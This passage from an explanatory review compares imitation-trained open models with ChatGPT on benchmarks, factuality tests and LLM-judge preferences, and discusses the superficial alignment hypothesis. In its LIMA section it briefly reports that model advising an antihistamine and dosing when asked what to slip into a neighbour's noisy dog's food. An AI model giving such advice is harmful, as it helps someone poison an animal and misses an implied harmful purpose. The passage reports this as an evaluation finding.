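One test of the correction for length used a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the opponent and so had a win rate of 50 percent by definition. Asking it for as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3 percent, and asking it to be concise lowered it to 22.9 percent. The correction changed these rates to 51.6 and 41.9 percent. It also raised the win rate of an earlier GPT-4 model, whose answers were just over half as long as the opponent's, from 15.8 to 30.2 percent, moving it up 20 places on the leaderboard. Alpaca-7B rose only from 2.6 to 5.9 percent against this much stronger opponent, so length explained only a small part of its deficit.

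The correction also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to the votes on Chatbot Arena, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. That improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers acknowledged that the voters might focus on surface features too. The correction assumes that length should not count, so it can remove credit that a fuller answer deserves. Most importantly for imitation models, it does not account for accuracy. If an imitation model's answers are as long as ChatGPT's but contain more errors, the length term is close to zero and the correction changes almost nothing.

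### Style bias in newer judges

Style still affects newer models' ratings. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models from 2024 and 2025 compare pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation for headings, bold type and lists. Four of them strongly favored markdown. The share of verdicts for markdown exceeded the share for plain prose by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 40 for Llama 3.3 70B and only 10 for GPT-4o.

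Readability does not seem to explain this. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average, while the four model judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. Two annotators are too few to settle the question, though, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which rich formatting and fake references swayed both human and model judges.

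The evidence on length is less consistent. Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 often preferred a padded answer to the original, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench for any of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. This is surprising because people also tend to choose longer answers, so a judge that agreed with them should show some correlation. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and warned against concluding that the bias had disappeared. They did not test formatting.

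Judges have improved far more clearly at recognising correct answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on difficult pairs of answers in which one is objectively right. In the original study, a judge based on GPT-4o picked the right answer 57 percent of the time, little better than chance. Using a different procedure, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 67 percent, GPT-5.4 81 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both about 96 percent.

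## Tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving

Tests with known answers don't rely on raters' judgment. Gudibande and colleagues ran three such tests in May 2023: Natural Questions, MMLU and HumanEval. They added a news summarization test and GSM8K, a set of maths problems, for the 2024 conference version. They had already concluded in the May version that imitation fell short on facts, code and problem solving, but the maths results, which bear most directly on problem solving, came only with the 2024 version.

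### The five tests

One question in Natural Questions is who sang "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire" in the film *High Society* (Frank Sinatra). The team scored answers by exact match, giving a point only when an answer matched a reference answer. The test was 3-shot, meaning the prompt showed the model three solved examples before each question.

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The team showed the model five solved examples, then counted the answer letter it gave the highest probability as its choice, so the model did not have to write anything.

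HumanEval has 164 programming problems. Each gives the opening of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. The team gave the models no examples for this test.

GSM8K has grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. The prompt contained six examples with the reasoning written out, a format known as chain of thought, and the model was supposed to reason the same way before answering.

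To test summarization, the team had the models summarize articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and compared the results with reference summaries. The main measure, ROUGE-1, is based on the single words that the two summaries share. ROUGE-2 is based on shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both summaries in the same order. None of these scores measures whether a summary is true.

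### Broad imitation against the base model

On Natural Questions, MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, the models trained on broad imitation data did no better than LLaMA-13B without fine-tuning, and did worse on some. Adding more imitation data did not change this. But scores rose steadily on all four tests when the team used larger base models with the same type of data.

Gudibande and colleagues published the MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K results only as charts, but they gave exact scores for Natural Questions. A useful way to read those scores is as a share of the gap between the base model and its teacher:

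$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{fine-tuned score} - \text{base score}}{\text{teacher score} - \text{base score}}$$

A model that reaches its teacher's score has closed 100 percent of the gap. A negative share means that fine-tuning lowered the score.

| Natural Questions | Base model | Broad imitation | Targeted imitation | ChatGPT | Gap closed, broad | Gap closed, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
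| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 | −50% | 36% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 | −45% | 64% |

The 13B model started 11 points behind ChatGPT. Broad imitation lowered its score by 5 points, while targeted imitation raised it by 7. The scores are rounded to whole numbers, so the percentages of the gap closed are approximate. Rounding alone would allow values from −33 to −60 percent for broad imitation and from 55 to 73 percent for targeted imitation, but it could not change whether the gap widened or narrowed.

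On this test, the 13B model scored lower after broad imitation training than the 7B model did without fine-tuning, even though crowdworkers rated the imitation models highly.

The table also qualifies the team's advice to build better base models instead of collecting imitation data. The 7B model with targeted data scored 22, two points more than the 13B base model. For someone who only needs short answers to factual questions, 6,000 cheap examples improved the score more than nearly doubling the model's size did. The advice is sounder for general ability, since nobody can collect targeted data for every request.

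### The exception: summarization

Both versions of the paper state that broad imitation did not improve performance on any test the team ran. That was true of the three tests in May 2023, but not of the summarization results the team later added to the same table.

| Summarization | Base model | Broad imitation | Targeted imitation | ChatGPT | Gap closed, broad | Gap closed, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
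| 7B, ROUGE-1 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 39.9 | 37% | 40% |
| 7B, ROUGE-2 | 9.7 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 17.0 | 22% | 32% |
| 7B, ROUGE-L | 15.7 | 19.1 | 19.2 | 25.9 | 34% | 34% |
| 13B, ROUGE-1 | 27.3 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 39.9 | 27% | 51% |
| 13B, ROUGE-2 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 17.0 | 5% | 33% |
| 13B, ROUGE-L | 19.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 25.9 | 17% | 34% |

Broad imitation raised the 7B model's ROUGE-1 score from 22.2 to 28.7, above that of the 13B base model. This closed 37 percent of the gap, nearly as much as the 40 percent closed by targeted imitation. The team called the gain from broad imitation slight, which is fair for the 13B model's ROUGE-2 score, which barely moved, but understates the 7B model's improvement on ROUGE-1.

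The gain is more surprising because little of the broad data involved summarization. Of the 50 ShareGPT requests that the team sorted by hand, only two (4 percent) were for summaries. The targeted set had ChatGPT summaries of 200,000 passages, but these passages came from Reddit posts rather than news articles, so the set matched the test less closely than the targeted data for Natural Questions did.

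A likely reason is that everything a model needs to write a summary is in the article. The difficulty is picking the main points, keeping to them and stopping. Base models often drift off task, and imitation data of any kind teaches them to stay on it. If this is right, broad imitation should help most on tasks that depend on following the request and least on tasks that depend on remembered facts. ROUGE scores cannot confirm this, though, because part of the gain could come from summaries that happened to be closer to the references in length or wording.

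### Chatty answers and exact match

Exact-match scoring might explain some of the losses on Natural Questions. ChatGPT tends to answer in full sentences, and a model trained to imitate it might do the same. A correct answer such as "The song was performed by Frank Sinatra" would then lose credit because it does not exactly match "Frank Sinatra".

The prompt in the appendix of the conference version was designed to prevent this. It describes the model as a concise question-answering service, gives three examples with one- or two-word answers, and sets a limit of two words. The caption of the results table labels the test zero-shot, meaning without examples, but the main text and the appendix both describe three. A model that followed these instructions would not lose points for being chatty. But the team did not report how often the imitation models followed them, or how the scores would change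 if any answer containing the right name counted as correct.

The targeted results give the objection some support. The 6,000 targeted examples had short answers in the format that scores well on the test. They could hardly have contained the answers to most of the test questions, yet training on them raised the 13B model's score from 20 to 27. Much of that gain probably came from learning how to answer, which would mean that LLaMA-13B already had the facts for more questions than its base score suggests. If so, the fall to 15 after broad imitation may only mean that the model became worse at producing facts in this format, not that it lost any.

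Gudibande and colleagues partly accept this. They attribute the losses to a tension between conversational training data and the form of the tests, and leave open whether mixing some of the original pre-training text into the fine-tuning data would prevent the losses.

Wordiness plausibly explains part of the loss on Natural Questions, but it does not explain the overall lack of improvement. On MMLU, the model writes no answer that could be too wordy, and broad imitation still brought no gain.

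### Whether ChatGPT had seen the questions

The team also cautioned that ChatGPT's undisclosed training data might have included the test questions and their answers. That would have inflated ChatGPT's scores and made the gap look wider than it was.

Contamination would affect the percentages but not the main finding. It could make imitation models look further behind ChatGPT than they were, but it could not hide an improvement over LLaMA. If ChatGPT would have scored only 27 on Natural Questions it had never seen, targeted imitation would have closed the whole gap for the 13B model. The model trained on broad data would still have been 5 points below its own base model, because that comparison does not involve ChatGPT.

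### Tests and preferences on the same models

In June 2023, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published a broader, independent study, *How Far Can Camels Go?* They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B separately on each of 12 public datasets and then on mixtures of them. One dataset was broad imitation data much like Berkeley's, a copy of the ShareGPT conversations split into about 169,000 pieces. The researchers tested the same models on both targeted tests and AlpacaEval, which used GPT-4 as the judge.

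Besides MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, the researchers used BIG-Bench Hard (23 difficult reasoning tasks) and TyDi QA (factual questions in 11 languages). They ran most tests in two ways. The scores below are for LLaMA-13B before and after training on ShareGPT.

| Test | Base model | After ShareGPT | ChatGPT | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no examples | 42.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 | 27% |
| MMLU, five examples | 46.4 | 47.7 | 69.9 | 6% |
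| GSM8K, reasoning written out | 14.5 | 27.0 | 76.0 | 20% |
| GSM8K, answer only | 7.0 | 6.0 | 32.5 | −4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning written out | 39.3 | 40.4 | 66.1 | 4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, answer only | 37.1 | 23.1 | 49.0 | −118% |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 16.2 | 16.1 | 72.2 | 0% |
| HumanEval, best of ten attempts | 28.6 | 34.1 | 88.4 | 9% |
| TyDi QA, passage supplied | 43.2 | 30.5 | 51.9 | −146% |
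| TyDi QA, from memory | 11.5 | 7.1 | 20.0 | −52% |

The results mostly agree with the Berkeley team's. The model did not close as much as a third of the gap on any test, and its score for code on a single attempt did not change. The test most like Natural Questions is TyDi QA without a supplied passage, where the model has to answer from memory. The loss there was 52 percent of the gap, close to the 45 to 50 percent that the Berkeley team found.

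Most of the gain on MMLU disappears when the prompt includes five examples. The examples show the base model what an answer should look like, which suggests that the 7-point gain without them came largely from learning the format. But even with five examples, training on ShareGPT raised the smaller LLaMA 7B's score from 33.8 to 39.5. Zheng and colleagues had also found that more ShareGPT data raised Vicuna-7B's MMLU score. So the Berkeley finding of no gain on MMLU does not hold for every model and training set.

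The maths result conflicts with Berkeley's more clearly. The 13B model's score almost doubled with the reasoning written out, a gain of 12.5 points. With a sample of 200 problems, a difference of this kind has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. But the 7B model did not improve (10.0 before and 9.5 after). The training data, the number of passes through it and the example prompts all differed from Berkeley's, and neither study isolates the cause.

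The same table offers better evidence on chatty answers than anything in the Berkeley paper. The TyDi QA score still fell by almost 13 points when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. The model only had to find the answer in the passage, so forgotten facts cannot explain the drop. Either its answers had the wrong form or it had become worse at reading languages other than English. The researchers suspected both the style of the training data and its lack of multilingual text.

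Results on BIG-Bench Hard suggest more directly that the answer format affected the scores. The model kept its score when it could write out its reasoning but lost 14 points when it had to answer immediately. The 7B model's answer-only score fell from 32.2 to 9.7. A model that had become worse at reasoning should have lost points in both cases. Chat training apparently made these models bad at giving answers without reasoning, so a test that accepts only such answers will understate what they can do.

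Broad imitation helped a great deal on one test, TruthfulQA, which consists of 818 questions that invite common misconceptions. Two trained models judge whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. The share of answers that were both rose from about a quarter for LLaMA-13B to 60 percent after training on ShareGPT, which closed roughly 70 percent of the gap to ChatGPT's 75.2 percent. Refusals do not explain the gain, since 91 percent of the model's answers were still informative. Avoiding a popular myth may depend less on knowing more facts than on not repeating the most familiar text, and imitation seems able to teach that.

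#### GPT-4's favourite was not the best on the tests

GPT-4 rated the model trained on ShareGPT highest of all the 13B models, judging it better than text-davinci-003 in 70.5 percent of comparisons, against 83.6 percent for ChatGPT. The researchers trained their own model, Tülu, on a mixture of human-written data and answers by OpenAI models, including ShareGPT.

| 13B models | MMLU, no examples | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDi QA, with passage | HumanEval, best of ten | AlpacaEval win rate |
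|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT only | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Tülu | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |
| Flan V2 only | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |

Tülu matched or beat the ShareGPT model on all five tests, but its win rate was 14 points lower. The model trained on Flan V2, a collection of older language tasks with short answers, had the highest MMLU score of the three, yet GPT-4 chose its answers only 3 percent of the time. The 65-billion-parameter version of Tülu scored 59 on GSM8K and also had a lower win rate than the ShareGPT model.

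Win rates correlated much more closely with the number of different words in the answers than with test scores. Among the 13B models, the correlation between win rate and the average number of unique tokens per answer was 0.96. A dummy judge that always chose the answer with more unique tokens produced win rates similar to GPT-4's, though generally higher. A model trained on answers of about 30 tokens, like those in Flan V2, would disappoint most people who wanted an email written, so the correlation doesn't mean that GPT-4 was counting tokens. But ranking these models by GPT-4's preference would have put them in the wrong order for anyone who needed arithmetic.

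Careful human raters agreed more closely with the test results. The researchers recruited 18 colleagues and students with university degrees to rate answers to 332 instructions, and encouraged them to look things up. These raters preferred the 65B Tülu to the 7B version but rated it clearly below ChatGPT. They also judged whether each answer was acceptable on its own, meaning that it did what the user asked without significant errors. By that measure, a 65B model trained only on human-written data did better than the 7B Tülu, whereas GPT-4 preferred the 7B Tülu.

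#### Better base models and more varied data

The Tülu study also offers a cleaner test of Berkeley's claim about base models. It trained four base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the same data mixture.

| Base model | Tokens in original training | MMLU, no examples | GSM8K | HumanEval, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 32.6 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 34.8 | 16.0 | 20.9 |
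| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 25.0 | 29.1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 37.0 | 33.9 |

The four models have roughly the same size and fine-tuning data, and their scores rise with the amount of text used in the original training. The models differ in other ways too, so the amount of text may not be the only reason. But the quality of the base model clearly matters, even at the same size.

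*How Far Can Camels Go?* is more hopeful about imitation than the Berkeley paper. It agrees that existing datasets did not bring open models up to ChatGPT's level, but argues that imitation data could bring large improvements if it covered a wide enough range of skills. Some of its results support this. Training on about 20,000 coding examples generated by text-davinci-003 raised LLaMA-13B's single-attempt score on HumanEval from 16.2 to 21.3, whereas training on Alpaca's general-purpose examples, also generated by text-davinci-003, lowered it to 14.6.

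Tülu's maths score is weaker evidence that imitation helps. It rose to 40.5, but training on a set of human-annotated reasoning examples alone raised it to 40.0, so most of the gain probably did not come from imitation. In mid-2023 it was still unclear whether much richer imitation data would do better, and later models such as Orca were attempts to find out.

The study's headline figure is that the best open model on each evaluation reached, on average, 87 percent of ChatGPT's score. As with Vicuna's 90 percent, most of that comes from the base model. LLaMA-65B without any fine-tuning already averages about 80 percent of ChatGPT's score on the five tests other than AlpacaEval.

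### Counting true statements in biographies

All of these tests ask for something short or rigidly formatted, while people mostly used the imitation models to write longer text. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, measured how much of such text was true. They asked models for biographies of people who have a Wikipedia page and split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. They then checked every fact against Wikipedia. The score for a biography $y$ is

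$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } y \text{ that Wikipedia supports}}{\text{number of facts in } y}$$

and a model's score is the average over all the biographies that it agreed to write. In one example, a single sentence about the television appearances of the performer Ylona Garcia contains eight facts. Wikipedia supports four of them, such as her appearance in the variety show *ASAP*. It does not support her appearance in two other programmes, and the checkers marked the statements that these two are television shows as irrelevant. The sentence therefore scores 50 percent.

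This method avoids the problem with exact match because a model can answer at any length and in any style. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates its three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies suit the first and third assumptions better than most kinds of text. The second means that a wrong profession counts no more than a wrong detail about a minor film role.

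Human fact-checkers first scored biographies of 183 people. ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent, and text-davinci-003, which generated Alpaca's training data, scored 42.5 percent. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure. Min and colleagues then built an automatic checker that looks up passages in Wikipedia and uses a language model to judge whether those passages support each fact. The best version for each model came within 2 points of the human scores. They used the checker to score biographies of 500 other people written by 12 models, including Alpaca and Vicuna.

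Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both scored around 40 percent, although their biographies differed. These scores were good for open models (MPT Chat, of the same size, scored 30 percent and StableLM 17 percent) but well below ChatGPT's. Within each family, larger models were more accurate.

| Model | Biographies written | Facts per biography | Share supported | Supported facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
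| ChatGPT | 84% | 37.0 | 58% | about 22 | about 15 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91% | 45.6 | about 40% | about 18 | about 27 |
| Alpaca 7B | 100% | 17.4 | about 40% | about 7 | about 10 |

The last two columns are rough, since they multiply averages and use ChatGPT's score from the smaller, human-checked set. They still show how test results and crowd ratings could differ. Vicuna 7B wrote longer biographies than ChatGPT, with more facts in them, so a reader who did not check them would see a more detailed answer. But they also contained nearly twice as many statements that Wikipedia did not support.

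Alpaca's accuracy was close to the 42.5 percent of its teacher, text-davinci-003, but this may be partly because Alpaca stopped early. Its biographies had 17 facts on average, compared with about 28 for text-davinci-003, and in the human-checked set the later parts of a biography were much less accurate than the beginning. The measure does not penalize a model for leaving things out or declining to answer, so Min and colleagues recommend publishing the number of facts and the rate of refusals alongside it.

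The study did not test LLaMA without fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether imitation made the model more or less accurate, only that the imitation model was less accurate than ChatGPT. Gaps in Wikipedia are a smaller concern, because when the team searched the whole web for 30 claims by ChatGPT about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, it confirmed only three. Checking a biography by hand cost about four dollars, or roughly 10 to 16 minutes of work at the fact-checkers' rates of 15 to 25 dollars an hour.

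## What imitation training changed in the answers

Broad imitation did little to improve LLaMA's test scores, but it changed how the model's answers looked. Gudibande and colleagues measured this change by comparing ChatGPT's answers with those from LLaMA without fine-tuning and from imitation models trained on 20, 80 and 150 million tokens.

### Lists, length and tone

ChatGPT rarely answers a request exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect imitation would often differ from any one of its answers. The team therefore had ChatGPT answer the requests again and used the similarity between its two sets of answers as a rough upper limit for the imitation models' similarity to ChatGPT.

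| Compared with ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

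Training on 150 million tokens closed the gap between LLaMA and the second ChatGPT answer by 97 percent for lists, 94 percent for length, 87 percent for summary paragraphs and 77 percent for shared words. The gap in tone had already closed at 20 million tokens, when the other four had closed by between 53 and 79 percent. After that, only the use of lists rose much.

The models stayed furthest from the ceiling on shared words. This measure depends on content more than the others do, because two correct answers to the same question tend to mention the same names and technical terms.

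The measures for lists and summary paragraphs are a little lenient. They count only the requests where ChatGPT used one, so a model that put a list in every answer would score 100 percent on lists. The correlation in length is harder to raise, because a model has to vary the length of its answers as ChatGPT does. The team does not give the number of requests behind the table, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the jump from LLaMA to the imitation models is far too large for that.

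### The actor-critic answer

The Berkeley paper illustrates the problem with one request: "How does actor critic improve over REINFORCE?"

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. REINFORCE is one of the simplest methods. For example, the program plays a game to the end, adds up its points, and makes the moves it chose more likely in proportion to the total. This is a noisy way to learn because a poor move gets credit whenever the game goes well for other reasons.

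Actor-critic methods add a critic, which learns to predict how many points a position usually leads to. The actor, which chooses the moves, learns from the difference between the result and that prediction. If a position usually leads to 10 points and this time led to 12, REINFORCE credits the move with all 12, while an actor-critic method credits it with 2. A good answer to the question has to explain that the critic makes learning less noisy.

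ChatGPT's answer does explain this. It opens with a short overview, lists three numbered differences and closes with a paragraph beginning "Overall". It is right about the critic and about learning from the difference between the result and the prediction. The remaining point, that actor-critic methods use function approximation (such as a neural network), is not really a difference, since REINFORCE can use it too.

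The imitation model's answer has the same layout, including the "Overall", but it lists four numbered differences instead of three, and all four are wrong. According to the list, REINFORCE has a separate critic and a separate actor for each action, but it has no critic and only one actor. The list also distinguishes learning "the policy and actor" together from learning them separately, but the actor is the policy. The last item describes REINFORCE as relying on a critic's estimate, which it can't do without a critic.

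Gudibande and colleagues call this answer completely inaccurate, which is slightly harsh because its opening sentence correctly describes an actor-critic method as a combination of a policy and a value estimate. An attentive reader could even catch one of the errors without knowing the subject, since that sentence equates the actor with the policy and the list then treats them as two things. The answer shows that a model can reproduce the form of a technical comparison with almost none of the substance, but it is a single example that the team picked to make a point, so it cannot show how often such failures occurred.

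### Less toxic output

Some of what the models copied was useful in itself. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid offensive text and turn down questionable requests, and the imitation models picked up this behaviour from its answers. The Berkeley team tested them on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead a model to produce toxic language, and scored the output with an automatic toxicity detector. The imitation models' output was significantly less toxic than LLaMA's, and more imitation data reduced toxicity further.

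The chart of these results covers only scores from about 0.84 to 0.92, where higher means less toxic, so the average improvement, though real, was at most several hundredths. A model needs no expertise to decline an abusive request politely, so here copying the teacher's behaviour is the same as acquiring the ability. The imitators also did not have to collect their own examples of good refusals.

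### Why style transfers more easily than facts

Fine-tuning of this kind adjusts the model's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in ChatGPT's answer, and $p$ is the probability the model gives that token after the request and the earlier tokens. The loss falls when the model gives ChatGPT's wording a higher probability, whether or not that wording is true.

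Almost every answer in the training set has ChatGPT's tone, and a large share have its lists and closing summaries, so tens of thousands of examples adjust the model's weights in the same direction. A particular fact, such as what a critic does, may appear in only a few conversations or in none. The Berkeley team also went through its data only once, so the model had perhaps one chance to learn what belonged in this list.

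LLaMA's original training data also contained plenty of lists and confident explanations, so fine-tuning only had to make them more likely. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gives an example of how small such a change can be. When the researchers gave a base model only the simplest part of what its tuned counterpart had learned from fine-tuning, the words that changed were mostly ones that organise an answer. The model began with "To find" instead of going straight to a result, or wrote "Therefore" instead of "The". Because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it, a different opening can change the whole answer, and here the solutions became more orderly and were correct more often. A change in style can therefore improve accuracy when the model already has what it needs to solve the problem.

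Gudibande and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their results. They agreed with a view, which they credit to a 2023 talk by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, that a model gets its abilities mainly from its original training and that fine-tuning teaches it to use the knowledge it already has. If so, imitating ChatGPT could make LLaMA better at using its own knowledge but would not give it much of ChatGPT's.

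### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Earlier that month, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had proposed the same idea under the name "superficial alignment hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in its original training, and alignment (the training that turns it into an assistant) teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment.

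The team, mostly at Meta, built LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 750 from question-and-answer sites, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. The requests were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. LIMA tested how much a change of style could improve a strong base model, though it was not an imitation model, because people had written its training answers.

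Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answers as good or better in 65 percent of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58 percent with Google's Bard, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude and 43 percent with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a 65B model that the LIMA team had trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

Two smaller experiments test the hypothesis more directly. In one, the researchers trained 7B models on increasing amounts of data from the same source and had ChatGPT grade the models' answers for helpfulness. A sixteenfold increase in data did not improve the grades, but better answers and more varied requests in the training data did. In the other, they added 30 multi-turn conversations to LIMA's training set. The share of excellent replies in ten test conversations rose from 45 to 76 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42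 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty examples are hardly enough to teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so it must have had most of that ability already.

Refusals were almost as easy to teach. With 13 safety examples in its training set, LIMA responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive requests. It did less well when the harmful purpose was only implied. When asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's noisy dog, it recommended an antihistamine and gave dosing guidelines.

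These results are good evidence that a few examples can teach a model to behave like an assistant. They are weaker evidence about knowledge, because all the comparisons and grades came from people or models judging open-ended answers. If more data improves factual accuracy but not style, a judge who looks mainly at style will report no improvement. Zhou and colleagues ran no targeted tests that could have ruled this out.

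Later work also cast doubt on how much LIMA's careful selection of examples had contributed. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained models on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, used as judges, consistently rated these models above those trained on examples chosen for quality, including LIMA's. Model judges often favour long answers, so the result may reflect that bias as much as the value of the data.

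*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* supports the hypothesis without relying on fine-tuning. Its method, URIAL, leaves the weights unchanged and puts a carefully designed prompt with a few examples before each request. This greatly narrowed the gap between base models and fine-tuned ones. A prompt that short cannot contain the knowledge needed for every request, so that knowledge must come from the base model.

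### Challenges to the hypothesis

The strict version of the hypothesis predicts that performance should level off after a few examples. To test this, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on particular tasks, such as maths and coding, with up to 10,000 examples. Scores kept rising, roughly according to

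$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $P$ is the model's accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each case. Every doubling of the data multiplies the accuracy by the same factor. The pattern can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100 percent, but it held over the range they tried.

GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall. A model trained on 100 maths examples therefore produced solutions that looked right at a glance but were often wrong.

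The team also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test problems and the maths version solved 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4 percent of the time. But on questions that require combining two facts, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model by 57 percent to 20 percent.

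These results are evidence against the claim that a thousand examples are enough for any task. They don't show whether practice on maths problems taught the models new ways of reasoning or made them more reliable at reasoning they could already do. As in the Berkeley paper, examples of the task itself worked far better than general chat data, and better base models stayed ahead at every amount of training.

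Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a measure of how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

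$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use those weights. The complexity $C$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. The program might contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a small add-on to the weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program when a trained base model is available, but would need a very long one otherwise.

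No one can compute the exact minimum, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. For Olmo 3 32B, an open base model, 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) were enough to reach 72.2 percent on GSM8K. Without help, none of the three base models in the study had scored above 29.6 percent. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4 percent, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. This is consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that the last part of a task can take a lot of data.

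The study also doesn't rule out that fine-tuning and later training do more than reveal existing skills. The best GSM8K score the researchers could get from the base version of SmolLM3, a 3B model, was 58.4 percent. The version its developers had trained further reached 82.8 percent. Some of that gain may come from GSM8K's training problems, which were in the additional data.

That additional training now often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results instead of for matching an example. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that a small amount of fine-tuning on form alone was enough to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which then improved its reasoning. The experiment used a single model with 1 billion parameters. If the result holds for larger models, the hypothesis may describe fine-tuning on a few examples fairly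 well but still be wrong about the additional training as a whole.

### Training on facts the model does not know

If fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows, training it on answers beyond its knowledge can do harm. Suppose a training example asks who discovered a certain comet. If the base model knows, the example teaches it to state what it knows. If not, the model can still reduce the loss by confidently giving a plausible name, and enough examples like this may teach it to guess.

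Gudibande and colleagues warned that training a model on answers beyond its knowledge could teach it to guess, and that developers may therefore want to avoid imitating a better model. LLaMA did lack some of ChatGPT's knowledge. On Natural Questions, LLaMA-13B missed at least a third of the questions that ChatGPT answered correctly. But the team did not test whether training on such answers made its models guess more.

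Fine-tuning can add some facts to a model if the training is direct enough, but the model still can't use them fully. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that were too recent for Llama 3 8B to have learned about them. After fine-tuning on those questions and their answers, the base model answered 65 percent of them correctly, but only 37 percent of questions that required it to combine an event with another fact. A version first trained on such two-step questions scored 81 and 55 percent on the two sets, though invented events remained a major source of error for both models.

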